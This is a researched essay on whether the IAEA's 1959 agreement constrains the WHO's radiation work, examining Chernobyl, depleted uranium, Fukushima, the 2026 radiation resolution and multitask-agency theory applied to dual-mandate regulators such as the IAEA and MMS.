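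*The Politics of Radiation Protection* summarises a more critical history by Linda Richards, who worked in the archives of several of these organisations. Richards argues that the WHO's leaders saw protection from radiation as part of a human right to health, and that American scientists defeated this approach with one that weighed risks against benefits. The United States was also the WHO's largest funder, which gave it influence over the WHO's experts.

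There is good evidence of American influence on the WHO. The WHO held its first international course in radiation protection, in Stockholm in 1955, together with the US Atomic Energy Commission. In 1961 a WHO expert committee organised by Austin Brues, a scientist from the American atomic programme, concluded that public anxiety about radiation was drawing attention away from chemical pollution and smoking. That concern was reasonable, because smoking was killing far more people than radioactive fallout. But a WHO that drew its experts from the same circle as the IAEA would often reach similar conclusions without any pressure from the IAEA.

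The duty to consult in the 1959 agreement is mutual, has no exception for medicine, and does not make either organisation subordinate. Richards goes further than the text supports when she treats the WHO as a subordinate agency that had to contact the IAEA before doing anything on radiation outside medicine. She also places the agreement amid disputes between the two organisations in the spring of 1959. Those disputes may well have been real, but they cannot explain the wording, which the IAEA's Board had approved in September 1958.

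Her archival evidence from 1963 and 1964 is more useful, because it shows what the two organisations thought the agreement allowed. The IAEA planned an expert panel on what radiation doses the public could accept in an emergency, such as a nuclear power plant accident. Candau objected, telling Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's Director General, that it was "particularly inappropriate" for an atomic energy agency to issue basic recommendations on how much radiation the public could receive. Some countries had once let the people who promoted atomic energy also take charge of public health, and Candau did not want developing countries to repeat the mistake.

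This is an early and unusually clear complaint by the head of a UN agency about a conflict of mandates. It concerned health, where the dual mandate is hardest to defend. An emergency limit determines when a government must move people out of their homes. A stricter limit makes reactors look more dangerous and raises the cost of an accident, so an agency that promotes reactors has reason to prefer a looser one, even if every scientist on its panel is honest.

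Candau was also defending the WHO's remit. He complained that the IAEA was planning health meetings in Korea, Senegal, Tunisia, Nigeria and Pakistan that should have been the WHO's responsibility. The IAEA also wanted to classify hospitals that used radioactive materials as "small nuclear establishments", which could have taken much of their radiation work away from the WHO. Candau thought that many poor countries needed clean water and sanitation more urgently than nuclear medicine. The IAEA's staff feared that the WHO's claims could cost their agency almost $1.4 million, or 60% of the money it expected for 1964 from a UN fund for technical assistance.

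Neither side behaved as if the agreement gave the IAEA a veto. Four years after the WHO signed it, Candau claimed that environmental radioactive pollution was the WHO's responsibility, and he protested in writing when he thought the IAEA had gone too far. The IAEA's staff replied that the WHO lacked the expertise to do the work, an argument they would not have needed if they could have forbidden it. They also admitted among themselves that having the WHO as a co-sponsor made their rules more legitimate, especially in hospitals. Each organisation complained that the other planned meetings without consulting it, so neither was reliably observing even the basic duty to consult in Article I(3).

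The agreement did not help Candau much either. It entitled him to be consulted about public dose limits but not to decide them, which was formally the same right the IAEA had over the WHO's studies. The IAEA had the stronger position in practice, because it already had a clear duty to write safety standards and the WHO was asking it to stop.

The two organisations continued to cooperate where they wanted the same thing. Many hospitals had no reliable way to check whether their radiotherapy machines were giving patients the intended dose. In 1964 and 1965 the IAEA ran a trial with eleven institutions, using dosimeters sent by post. These contained a solution that changed chemically when exposed to radiation, so measurements made in different places could be compared. By 1967, Rentetzi recounts, the agency was providing a postal service of this kind together with the WHO. Both organisations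 had reason to want accurate doses, because errors could harm patients and discredit nuclear medicine, which the IAEA promoted.

These letters are good evidence that the IAEA had no formal veto in the first years of the agreement. They are weaker evidence for the WHO's broader claim that the agreement has never restricted its work, because archives seldom include records of studies that officials decided not to propose.

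### Who leads on radiation now?

Governments returned to the division of work on 23 May 2026, when the World Health Assembly adopted the resolution *Radiation and health* (2026). The WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly daily update* (2026) describes it as the members' first comprehensive approach to radiation and health. The resolution covers ionizing radiation and weaker kinds such as ultraviolet light. In it, members affirm the WHO's "principal role in providing guidance on radiation and health", in collaboration with the IAEA and others.

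That is closer to the recognition the WHO failed to get in 1959, but it comes from the WHO's own members and does not bind the IAEA. It does not mention the 1959 agreement or change the duty to consult. The resolution also asks the WHO's Director-General to map which organisations do what on radiation and health, identify gaps and report in 2028, with specific attention to the WHO's own mandate. This would be a good opportunity to settle who should lead on public dose limits. The World Health Assembly wants the WHO to consult its members and work with other international organisations on the mapping, so the IAEA will probably contribute.

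### The question the court would not answer

The WHO did once meet a firm legal limit on its nuclear work, but the limit came from the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states and gives legal opinions to UN bodies. In May 1993 the World Health Assembly voted, over some opposition, to ask the court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break its obligations under international law, including the WHO's Constitution, given the weapons' effects on health and the environment.

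On 8 July 1996, the International Court of Justice decided by eleven votes to three that it could not give the opinion the WHO had requested. *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) gives three conditions for such an opinion. The UN must have authorised the agency to ask, the question must be a legal one, and it must arise within the scope of the agency's activities. The Court found that the WHO's request met only the first two.

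The judges distinguished between what nuclear weapons do to people and whether using them is lawful. The WHO's Constitution allows it to deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, "or of any other hazardous activity", and to take preventive measures. But a bomb would cause the same injuries whether or not its use was legal, so the WHO did not need to settle the legal question to do its job. In 1983 and 1987 the WHO had produced reports on the health effects of nuclear war, and the judges did not object to them.

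The World Health Assembly had argued that doctors can do very little after a nuclear attack, so only prevention is effective, and prevention requires clarity about the law. The argument is serious because a clear ban might make an attack less likely. The court replied that the WHO could take only preventive measures within its functions. It also noted that, in the 1987 report, experts had said it was not for them to outline the political steps that might remove the threat of nuclear war.

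The judges relied on the "principle of speciality". Unlike a state, which can act on any subject, an international organisation has only the powers its members have given it and any others it needs to do its work. The judges confined the WHO to public health and held that it could not take over the work of other UN bodies. Questions about armaments and the use of force belong to the UN itself. The court answered a similar question from the UN General Assembly on the same day.

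The opinion has consequences for reactors as well as bombs. A nuclear power plant would surely count as a hazardous activity if it released radiation, so the WHO can study the harm to health and recommend ways to prevent it. The WHO would find it harder to justify ruling on whether a country was entitled to build the plant. The International Court of Justice based this boundary on the WHO's Constitution, the UN Charter and the WHO's 1948 agreement with the UN. The judges did not refer to the IAEA, and the boundary would be the same without the 1959 agreement.

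## Was the WHO silenced on Chernobyl and later cases?

There is little direct evidence that the IAEA stopped the WHO from publishing anything about Chernobyl, although both organisations were at times too reassuring. The IAEA was slow to accept that the accident was giving children thyroid cancer, and the WHO announced a death toll that left out most of the people exposed. After Fukushima, though, the WHO published estimates of radiation doses that Japan's government thought were much too high.

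### What the critics say

IndependentWHO is a coalition of campaign groups formed to free the WHO from the IAEA's influence. Its founders include the People's Health Movement and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). In April 2007 its members began standing outside the WHO's headquarters in Geneva every working day from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., and they were still doing so four years later. IPS's *Fukushima, Chernobyl Raise Questions about WHO's Role* (2011) reports their claim that the 1959 agreement makes the WHO "subservient" to the IAEA. Down To Earth's *At atom's mercy* lists more specific complaints from the coalition's website, including that the WHO waited five years to visit the areas Chernobyl had contaminated and did not publish the proceedings of two conferences.

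Some critics want to change the agreement rather than end it. In 2000 the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), an American anti-nuclear group, proposed amendments to it in *Conflicting Mandates, Co-Opted Studies*. The amendments would end the IAEA's say in the WHO's studies of nuclear power and health, and would bar both agencies from keeping information about health risks confidential.

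Keith Baverstock, a British radiation scientist who worked at the WHO's European office from 1991 to 2003, wrote the most careful version of the charge with Dillwyn Williams, a specialist in thyroid cancer. In *The Chernobyl Accident 20 Years On* (2006), they argued that the WHO seemed to accept the IAEA's "dominant role" in investigating how nuclear accidents affect health. They wanted the UN to review both agencies. But they also blamed the WHO for infighting and poor management, which the IAEA did not cause and which ending the agreement would not fix.

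### The children's thyroid cancers

Chernobyl released a large amount of radioactive iodine-131, which got into milk. The thyroid absorbs iodine, so a child who drank the milk could receive a high dose to the thyroid and a low dose everywhere else. Half of the iodine-131 decays every eight days, so most of the exposure was over within two months.

In 1989 the Soviet government asked the WHO and the IAEA to assess the accident's consequences. The IAEA set up the International Chernobyl Project, in which the WHO had only a minor role. Foreign experts visited the contaminated areas in 1990 and published their findings in 1991. By then doctors in Belarus and Ukraine had noticed an increase in childhood thyroid cancer, which normally affects about one child in a million each year. They told the visiting team about their cases, but Baverstock and Williams write that the team apparently did not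 follow them up. The project's report predicted only that there "may be a statistically detectable increase" in thyroid cancer.

In September 1992, *Nature* published two letters showing that the increase had already begun. In one, three doctors from Belarus counted 131 cases in children, including two in 1986 and 55 in 1991. In the other, Baverstock, Williams and three colleagues supported the finding. Baverstock worked for the WHO at the time, so one of its own scientists helped announce the most important discovery about Chernobyl's effects on health.

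Many scientists outside the IAEA doubted the reports too. Swedish researchers had found no significant increase in thyroid cancer among patients given iodine-131 as a medical test or treatment. But hardly any of those patients were children, and later research on X-rays showed that the risk is highest in people exposed very young. The cancers in Belarus had also appeared sooner than most experts thought possible. NIRS objected to an IAEA definition under which a solid tumour caused by radiation appeared more than ten years after exposure. Anyone who applied it strictly would have ruled out the early thyroid cancers without examining them.

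According to Baverstock and Williams, senior IAEA officials remained hostile to the reports for several years. They suspect that the agency's duty to promote nuclear technology made the news unwelcome. Their explanation is plausible, but they were on the other side of the dispute and cite no document showing the officials' motives.

They also describe a possible conflict of interest in the United States. By 1992 American researchers had found that earlier studies greatly underestimated how much iodine-131 people had received from nuclear tests in Nevada. If iodine-131 caused cancer in children, the US government had a serious problem at home. The same division of the National Cancer Institute was responsible for both the Nevada estimates and American research on thyroid cancer after Chernobyl. The institute published the Nevada estimates only in 1997, after a newspaper obtained them.

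Doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers by 2005 among people who were children or adolescents at the time of the accident. Radiation caused a large share of them, and 15 patients had died, according to UNSCEAR figures that the WHO quotes. Treatment usually works, but Baverstock and Williams argue that the slow acceptance of the cancers delayed help to the affected countries.

The IAEA misjudged the harm to health from Chernobyl, and its role in promoting nuclear power may have made its officials more reluctant to change their minds. The WHO was not silent. Its European office worked on the thyroid cancers and later set up a project to improve diagnosis and treatment. But the WHO had left the main international assessment to the IAEA. If the WHO had led its own study in 1990, thyroid specialists might have examined the first cases two years earlier.

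### The missing conference papers

In November 1995 the WHO held a conference in Geneva on Chernobyl's health effects, but it never published the full proceedings in an accessible form. The Guardian makes the same complaint about a 2001 conference in Kyiv, and says papers from both meetings showed far more deaths and genetic damage than the UN agencies admitted.

The WHO replied that it had published the key papers from Geneva in a special issue of its Bulletin in 1996, and that anyone could ask for a copy. So it did not hide the Geneva conference, though outsiders cannot tell how it chose the "key" papers. The WHO does not mention the Kyiv conference in its list of work on Chernobyl.

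Baverstock and Williams suggest a more ordinary reason for the missing papers. They say the WHO prepared the Geneva conference badly and that the conference attracted "a significant number of dubious reports". Both men were critics of the WHO, so they had no obvious reason to make excuses for it.

The campaigners' best evidence is a 2001 interview with Hiroshi Nakajima, the WHO's Director-General in 1995. He told Wladimir Tchertkoff, a Swiss film-maker who supports the campaign, that the proceedings had not appeared because the IAEA had helped organise the conference, and that the IAEA had authority over atomic matters. Nakajima did not identify a paper the IAEA had objected to, and he was wrong about its authority, at least over health. But if the head of the WHO believed he needed the IAEA's approval, the agreement could restrain the WHO without giving the IAEA a veto.

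Many campaigners believe that the IAEA outranks the WHO. IPS says this is because the IAEA answers to the UN Security Council, while the WHO answers to a lesser UN body. The IAEA does report to the Security Council on threats to peace, but that gives it no power over medical research.

The IAEA held its own Chernobyl conference in Vienna in 1996 and published the proceedings. Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, presided. Baverstock and Williams complain that her closing statement, which they presume IAEA officials drafted, did not call for a properly funded long-term study of all possible health effects. This omission was probably a bigger loss than the missing papers from Geneva, because researchers can still obtain old papers but cannot easily reconstruct medical records that nobody kept.

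### How many people will Chernobyl kill?

By 2005 doctors could attribute about 50 deaths to radiation from Chernobyl. Of the workers who developed acute radiation sickness, 28 died within months, and about 20 more died over the following years. Every larger figure is a statistical estimate, because doctors usually can't distinguish a cancer caused by radiation from any other cancer.

Researchers usually predict deaths by applying the proportional rule, about 5% per sievert, to the collective dose, which is the sum of everyone's individual doses in person-sieverts. The prediction depends heavily on how many lightly exposed people they include.

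The best-known estimate comes from the Chernobyl Forum, which the IAEA started in 2003. The Forum was a group of eight UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. The WHO and its International Agency for Research on Cancer published higher figures in 2006. By far the highest estimate in the table comes from a 2009 book by the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues.

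| Predicted deaths | Source | People covered | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4,000 | Chernobyl Forum, 2005 | About 600,000 people with the highest doses: clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas | Their lifetimes |
| About 9,000 | WHO, 2006 | The same people, plus about 5 million in other contaminated parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine | Their lifetimes |
| 16,000 (range 7,000 to 38,000) | International Agency for Research on Cancer, 2006 | Europe | Up to 2065 |
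| About 60,000 | Baverstock and Williams, 2006 | Everyone in UNSCEAR's estimate of the collective dose, including people far from the accident | Their lifetimes |
| 985,000 | Yablokov and colleagues, 2009 | The whole world | 1986 to 2004 |

The estimates of 4,000 and 9,000 deaths are consistent, because the larger one covers more people. But when the WHO announced the findings in September 2005, in a press release headed "Chernobyl: The True Scale of the Accident", it said that "a total of up to 4000 people" could eventually die. A reader would naturally assume that this covered everyone. Baverstock and Williams point out that the body of the health report implied more than twice as many deaths.

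Predictions for people who received small doses are less certain, which is a fair reason to report them separately but not to call 4,000 a total. The IAEA may have influenced the tone, since the Forum was its idea. A UN mission had proposed a research board with scientists who held a wide range of views, and Baverstock and Williams regret that the Forum, with a narrower membership, took its place. But the WHO says it carried out the health assessment independently while the IAEA studied the environment. If so, the WHO was responsible for its own misleading announcement.

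The WHO did not suppress the larger numbers either. It published the evidence for 9,000 deaths, and its 2011 answer to critics includes the cancer agency's prediction of 25,000 extra cancers in Europe, 16,000 of them fatal.

Most of the gap between 16,000 and 60,000 comes from two assumptions. In 1988 UNSCEAR had estimated a collective dose of about 600,000 person-sieverts, and the cancer agency used less than half of that. Baverstock and Williams used all of it, and their result implies a risk of about 10% per sievert. Radiation protection experts normally halve the risk found in atomic bomb survivors when a dose is low or spread over a long time, which gives about 5%. Baverstock and Williams cite newer research suggesting that low doses may be no less harmful per sievert. Their estimate is high but defensible, and they stress that nobody can yet predict the toll with confidence.

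The figure of 985,000 deaths is not credible. Yablokov and his colleagues compared death rates in more and less contaminated regions and attributed the difference to Chernobyl, without adequately accounting for other causes such as poverty, alcohol and smoking. Death rates rose across most of the former Soviet Union in those years, and the WHO notes that cancer was already increasing in the affected areas before the accident. For the figure to be right, each sievert would have to cause about 16 times as many deaths as Baverstock and Williams assumed, all within 18 years. The New York Academy of Sciences, which published the book in English, later said it had not commissioned the work or arranged for peer review.

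The WHO had good scientific reasons for refusing to accept this book, though IndependentWHO treats the refusal as evidence of a cover-up. The figure of fewer than 50 deaths covers only those that doctors had already attributed to radiation. The coalition confuses it with the number the WHO expected in the long run when it accuses the WHO of estimating fewer than 50 deaths in all.

### The depleted-uranium paper

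Depleted uranium is the uranium left after a plant has removed much of the uranium-235 for reactor fuel or weapons. It is about 60% as radioactive as natural uranium, and armies use it in anti-tank shells because it is very dense. When a shell hits armour, some of the metal burns and turns into dust that people can inhale.

In 2001 the WHO published a review of the health risks of depleted uranium. Its coordinator for occupational and environmental health, Mike Repacholi, said people would need significant exposure before any effects appeared, according to the UN News article *UN agency releases new guidelines on depleted uranium's effects on health*. Baverstock, who was on the editorial team, wanted the review to cover laboratory research suggesting that depleted uranium could damage DNA and cause cancer. The team left it out. He then wrote a paper on the subject with two outside scientists,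 but the WHO refused him permission to submit it to a journal.

Both sides agree about the refusal but not about the reason. *WHO 'suppressed' scientific study into depleted uranium cancer fears in Iraq* (Edwards, 2004) reported Baverstock's belief that the WHO had given in to pressure from the IAEA. He cited "previous experience" rather than a particular message or meeting. The WHO called the allegation "totally unfounded". Repacholi said the IAEA's role had been "very minor" but did not explain what it was. He also said that parts of the study misrepresented what the WHO's experts considered the best science.

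Two years later Baverstock suggested a different culprit, the United States. When the BBC asked him whether it had put pressure on the WHO, he said that "could be the case". Stickler (2006) noted in *Depleted Uranium Weapons* that the research Baverstock wanted to cite came from a US Department of Defense laboratory, which is awkward for this theory.

Repacholi denied that anyone had pressured the WHO. He said the decision went up to the Director-General's office because a staff member's paper contradicting the official review would make the WHO look as if it was not in control. Protecting its image is a poor reason for the WHO to block a scientific paper. It could have let Baverstock publish with a note that the views were his own.

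The WHO did silence one of its scientists, but nobody has shown that the IAEA was behind it. The affair also shows that the WHO could be too reassuring even without outside pressure. Stickler told Repacholi that eight peer-reviewed studies had already suggested damage to DNA. Repacholi called them speculative and said the WHO published only what it knew to be established. An organisation that follows this rule will usually be late to warn of a new danger, because the first evidence is nearly always incomplete. Later laboratory studies supported the finding of DNA damage, though they do not prove that the dust has caused cancer in Iraq.

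Baverstock published a paper on his concerns in 2005, after leaving the WHO. The Guardian says the WHO sacked him in 2003 for raising them, but Edwards says he retired.

### The WHO's estimates for Fukushima

In its assessment of Fukushima, the WHO made assumptions that tended to exaggerate the harm. If the IAEA controlled what the WHO published about nuclear accidents, the assessment should have been as mild as the evidence allowed.

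The WHO began by estimating how much radiation people had received. Its first draft, from November 2011, put thyroid doses at 300 to 1,000 millisieverts for infants in Namie, a town near the power plant, and at 10 to 100 for infants in Tokyo and Osaka. Alarmed Japanese officials sent staff to Geneva, complained through diplomatic channels and supplied new data on food and evacuation. In *Tokyo says WHO overestimated Fukushima disaster radiation doses*, Oiwa quotes an official who feared that the draft would cause needless anxiety and "serve as negative publicity".

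The final report gave 100 to 200 millisieverts for infants in Namie and 1 to 10 for those in Tokyo and Osaka. Japan's government still thought these figures were too high. On 21 May 2012 its vice health minister raised the matter with the WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan. The WHO published the report anyway two days later.

Mikhail Balonov, a Russian scientist who worked on the estimates, said the team had revised them as better data arrived. Later evidence supports him, although a large reduction after a government's complaint looks suspicious. In 2014 UNSCEAR estimated thyroid doses of 47 to 83 millisieverts for infants who had been 20 to 30 kilometres from the plant. That was about half the WHO's figure, according to *The Japanese Government Demanded Revisions of the 2012 WHO Report on Fukushima* (Oiwa, 2014). The WHO's reduced figures were therefore probably still too high, whether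 or not Japanese pressure influenced them.

The main reason was that the WHO's experts had assumed the worst where they lacked information. They assumed that people living 20 to 30 kilometres from the plant had stayed there for four months, although many left much earlier. They also assumed that people in Fukushima Prefecture ate only local food.

In February 2013 the WHO used these doses to estimate the risk of cancer. WHO's *Global report on Fukushima nuclear accident details health risks* (2013) gives the results for the most contaminated area. For girls exposed as infants, the estimated lifetime risk of thyroid cancer rose by up to 70%. Because the disease is rare, this meant an increase from 0.75% to 1.25%, or one extra case for every 200 girls. For boys exposed as infants, the risk of leukaemia rose by around 7%. Outside the most contaminated parts of the prefecture, the experts did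 not expect an observable increase.

Japan's environment ministry said the WHO had overstated the danger, and the mayor of the evacuated village of Iitate accused it of raising fears. Greenpeace thought the WHO had understated the risk, according to the Taipei Times (2013). Gerry Thomas, a pathologist at Imperial College London, accused the WHO of hyping the risk, and Medical Xpress (2013) reports that the WHO acknowledged its dose estimates might be too high. Emilie van Deventer, who managed the reports for the WHO, told Oiwa that the agency's job was to protect health and that it had to avoid underestimating risks "at any cost".

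That is almost the opposite of the rule Repacholi had applied to depleted uranium. The WHO may have learned from the criticism over Chernobyl, or different managers may have taken different views. Either way, the difference is hard to reconcile with any standing order from the IAEA to play down radiation.

The IAEA also had no visible part in the work. WHO's *Health risk assessment from the nuclear accident* (2013) lists dozens of contributors and observers, none representing the IAEA. One observer came from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, so a government with a stake in the result had a closer view of the work than the IAEA did. This does not prove that the WHO was equally free in 1991, but the WHO had the same agreement with the IAEA both times.

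### Secrecy, poor data and a small staff

Several problems unrelated to the IAEA, including Soviet secrecy, help to explain the WHO's weak response to Chernobyl. The Soviet Union treated the accident as an internal matter and restricted access to medical data until 1989, and the WHO cannot send investigators into a country without its consent. This accounts for three of the five years that IndependentWHO says the WHO wasted.

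Poor data were a longer-lasting problem. Most early research was on thyroid doses, with much less on doses to the rest of the body. Many radiation cancers also take decades to appear. Twenty years after the atomic bombs, doctors in Japan had found increases only in leukaemia and thyroid cancer, and the rise in other solid cancers did not become clear until 1974. The data therefore left Chernobyl's effects uncertain and did not justify confident reassurance. Baverstock and Williams wrote that the phrase "no increase has been observed" too often conceals the lack of an adequate study.

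The WHO also organised its work badly. In 1991 its headquarters started a Chernobyl programme with more than $20 million, mainly from Japan. Baverstock and Williams say it spent much of this on unproductive pilot projects and equipment, and gave the largest share to Russia, the least exposed of the three countries. The WHO's European office ran a separate thyroid project that never had enough money. Relations with other organisations were so poor that the European Commission discouraged joint studies with the WHO for five years.

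Few people at the WHO work on radiation. Oiwa counted three full-time staff in 2014. Tchertkoff had claimed in 2011 that there were five, only two of them graduates and neither with relevant experience. Tchertkoff was hostile to the WHO, but both accounts describe a tiny team. The team relied on outside specialists to write most of the Fukushima reports.

A team this small has to rely on the same limited group of scientists as UNSCEAR and the IAEA. Balonov, for example, worked on both the WHO's and UNSCEAR's estimates for Fukushima, and had earlier served at the IAEA as scientific secretary of the Chernobyl Forum. These scientists may well be right, but relying on them makes the WHO less likely to offer an independent second opinion. When the WHO lacks the people to lead a study, the IAEA may also end up leading it by default. More staff would probably do more for the WHO's independence than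 a new agreement.

The WHO has instead been losing staff. The United States, which had provided about 18% of its funding, announced its withdrawal in January 2025. Modern Diplomacy's *WHO to Cut Over 2,000 Jobs by Mid-2026 Amid Funding Gap* (2025) reports that staff numbers were projected to fall by about a quarter, from 9,401 in January 2025 to 7,030 by June 2026. The WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, expected about 600 of the losses to be at headquarters, according to Devex's *WHO anticipates losing some 600 staff in Geneva*. These totals do not show how many people still work on radiation, but a team of three could lose a third of its capacity if one person left. The resolution on radiation and health that governments adopted in May 2026 gives the WHO more to do, including continuing to promote research into the effects of radiation.

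### The 2025 vote on nuclear war

In May 2025, when the World Health Assembly debated a new study of nuclear war, lack of money was also an argument against giving the WHO more nuclear work. In the Assembly's *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025), twelve countries, including Kazakhstan, Samoa and the Marshall Islands, proposed that the WHO update its earlier reports, the last from 1993, and report on its progress in 2029. Some of the sponsors had lived with fallout from nuclear tests.

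The Assembly approved the proposal by 84 votes to 14, with 28 abstentions. *WHO Mandated to Update of 30-Year-Old Review on Health Impacts* (Fletcher, 2025) reports that Russia and North Korea led the opposition, and that Britain, France and Germany also voted against it. The British delegate, speaking for about 16 European countries, said the study would duplicate the work of a UN scientific panel when the WHO had little money. Tedros replied that the WHO could keep costs down by working with other UN bodies, and that people needed a constant reminder of what nuclear war would do.

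The gap of more than 30 years since the last report is weak evidence of silencing. IPPNW's *We need to end nuclear weapons before they end us* (2025) says that the WHO's earlier mandate on nuclear weapons lapsed routinely in 2020. IPPNW co-founded IndependentWHO, so it would have had good reason to blame the IAEA if it had evidence. The vote is only a limited test of the IAEA's influence, because the IAEA does not promote nuclear weapons. It does show that several nuclear-armed governments were willing to openly oppose the WHO's work on radiation, and that a majority of the countries voting could overrule them.

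## Why would a body with two jobs favour one, and does splitting it help?

An agency with two jobs tends to favour the one whose results its superiors can see, even if its staff are honest and care about both. Splitting the agency removes some of the pressure to do this, but the results of good oversight remain just as hard to see, and the same politicians usually stay in charge. Governments have separated promotion from oversight in several national regulators, with mixed results.

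### Why effort moves to the visible task

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled mathematically what happens when an employer gives a worker several tasks but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. This gives the teacher a reason to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which tests measure badly, in favour of basic skills, which they measure fairly well.

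In the simplest version of the model, the worker divides effort between two tasks, and an hour on one is as tiring as an hour on the other. The worker spends each hour on whichever task pays more. If the employer pays for results on the first task and cannot measure the second, the second gets no effort. On a flat salary, the worker will still do some work, because people like to do a certain amount, and will divide it between the tasks as the employer asks. A flat salary can therefore be better than a bonus, even if the employer can measure the first task perfectly.

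When the tasks compete less directly and the employer can measure the first one exactly, the best bonus for it is:

best bonus = value of one more unit of the measured task − (units of the other task it displaces × value of each of those units)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra reactor project is worth 3 to a government, a safety review is worth 8, and the project takes time that would have produced half a review. The best bonus for an extra project is 3 − (0.5 × 8) = −1, so the government should discourage extra projects. But if work on one task makes the other easier, the same formula gives a larger bonus. This is a formal version of the 1946 argument that overseers need developers' knowledge.

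The rewards for IAEA officials are budgets, reappointments and further invitations from governments, rather than pay tied to the number of reactors. A Director General can announce how many scientists the agency has trained, but nobody can count the accidents that a good safety review prevented.

The model suggests that promotion should affect the three oversight jobs differently. Powerful governments want weapons inspectors' findings, while a safety reviewer's mistake may take years to be discovered and a mistaken estimate of cancer deaths may never be. We would therefore expect an agency to neglect weapons checks least and judgments of harm to health most. The IAEA's record roughly fits that order, though other explanations also fit the record.

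Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how an employer should divide many small tasks between two equally able workers. In their model, one worker should get all the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong bonuses, and the other should get the rest, with weaker bonuses and a lighter workload. This resembles a separation of functions. But they point out that some tasks, such as producing goods quickly and producing them well, cannot be separated. Dividing the tasks also doesn't make the hard-to-measure ones any easier to measure, so an agency devoted to oversight could still spend its time on paperwork it can count and neglect dangers that are hard to measure.

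### How much risk would each decision-maker accept?

Having two jobs can also distort a body's decisions about risk. In another example with invented numbers, an organisation has built something new, such as a reactor or an AI system, and must decide whether to release it. Release will bring a benefit of 10 but may cause an accident with a loss of 1,000. The builder gets the whole benefit but would bear only a fifth of the loss, or 200, because the rest would fall on other people.

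The builder gains on average if 200 times the risk is less than 10, so it proceeds when the risk is below 5%. A judge who counts the whole loss and the whole benefit proceeds only when the risk is below 1%. A judge who takes the blame for accidents but gets no credit for benefits proceeds only if the risk is zero.

| Risk of an accident | Average result for everyone | Average result for the builder | Average result for a judge who gets no credit for benefits |
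|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +9 | +9.8 | −1 |
| 0.5% | +5 | +9 | −5 |
| 3% | −20 | +4 | −30 |
| 6% | −50 | −2 | −60 |

At a risk of 3%, the builder doesn't lie about the risk but still goes ahead with something that leaves people worse off on average. At 0.1%, the judge who gets no credit for benefits turns down something well worth having. Taking the decision away from the builder can therefore replace recklessness with excessive caution. One remedy is to make the judge responsible for delay as well. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, notes that the US Food and Drug Administration must both keep unsafe drugs off the market and review new drugs promptly.

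These thresholds also affect how hard each of them looks for danger. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 4%, and more tests would settle which. The builder would release the product in either case, so it has no reason to pay for the tests. A judge who counts everything would release it at 0.5% and refuse at 4%, which makes the tests worth up to 2.5. The judge who gets no credit for benefits would refuse in either case, so the tests are no use to that judge. This kind of bias is hard for outsiders to find because the builder never collected the evidence, so there is no hidden evidence to uncover.

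A builder that had to pay for the whole loss would adopt the 1% threshold without a separate judge. But few organisations could pay for a nuclear disaster, and international agencies usually have immunity from lawsuits.

### Do agencies with several goals perform worse?

Biber applies the multitask model to American government and argues that agencies will neglect a goal if it is hard to measure and gets in the way of one that is easy to measure. This can happen without capture by industry, and even if the agency wants exactly what Congress wants. The US Forest Service, for example, was good at producing timber and slow to find out how its logging affected wildlife. It could have developed better measures, but its foresters had trained for timber production and hired people who thought as they did.

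Splitting is only one of the remedies Biber considers, and he thinks its use is quite limited. If separate agencies managed logging, grazing and recreation on the same land, they would need another agency to coordinate them, and that agency would inherit all the conflicting goals. Congress can instead take back a decision, as it did in 1964 when it reserved the power to designate wilderness areas. It can also make an agency study harm the agency would rather ignore, or let another agency comment on its plans or block them. The US Fish and Wildlife Service, for example, checks whether other agencies' projects threaten endangered species, and citizens can sue to enforce the law. Tougher outside checks take more time and lead to more litigation.

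The IAEA's radiotherapy work would be hard to split too, because an expert who helps a hospital install a machine must also teach the staff to use it safely.

Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail?*, disputes the common view that conflicting missions explain the regulatory failures behind the financial crisis, the 2010 Gulf oil spill and Fukushima. The book grew out of a dissertation in which Carrigan (2012) compared 144 US federal agencies, using scores out of 100 that the White House budget office gave government programmes between 2002 and 2008 for how well they achieved their goals.

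The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9, and the other 106 averaged 56.9. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap stayed about the same after Carrigan allowed for the agencies' budgets and political leanings, so joint mandates seem to go with worse performance.

However, the combined agencies scored 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on their other programmes. If they had been sacrificing regulation to their other work, regulation should have scored lower. Confusion or divided attention would explain the figures better. But the scores have an important weakness as a test of the multitask model, because they cover only what White House officials could assess, and the model is about work that nobody can assess well. The scores also favoured agencies with conservative leanings. They are fairly good evidence that combining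 jobs harms performance, but weaker evidence about which job suffers.

In a later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), Carrigan found that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people. The IAEA is in this position when it both helps a government build up a nuclear industry and inspects that industry.

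### The American offshore drilling agency

Carrigan's main case is the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which was part of the US Department of the Interior. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated the safety of their drilling. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). A month later the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, said MMS had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and decided to break it up. By October 2011 separate bodies handled revenue, leasing and safety.

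Carrigan found little sign that collecting revenue had weakened safety regulation. The revenue and offshore divisions worked in different places with different systems, and the offshore staff didn't pass on all the production data the auditors needed. Congress let MMS keep some of the rent from leases to pay for its offshore work, which critics objected to. But Congress fixed the amount in advance, and the rent came only from leases not yet producing oil. If anything, this gave MMS a small reason to approve fewer wells.

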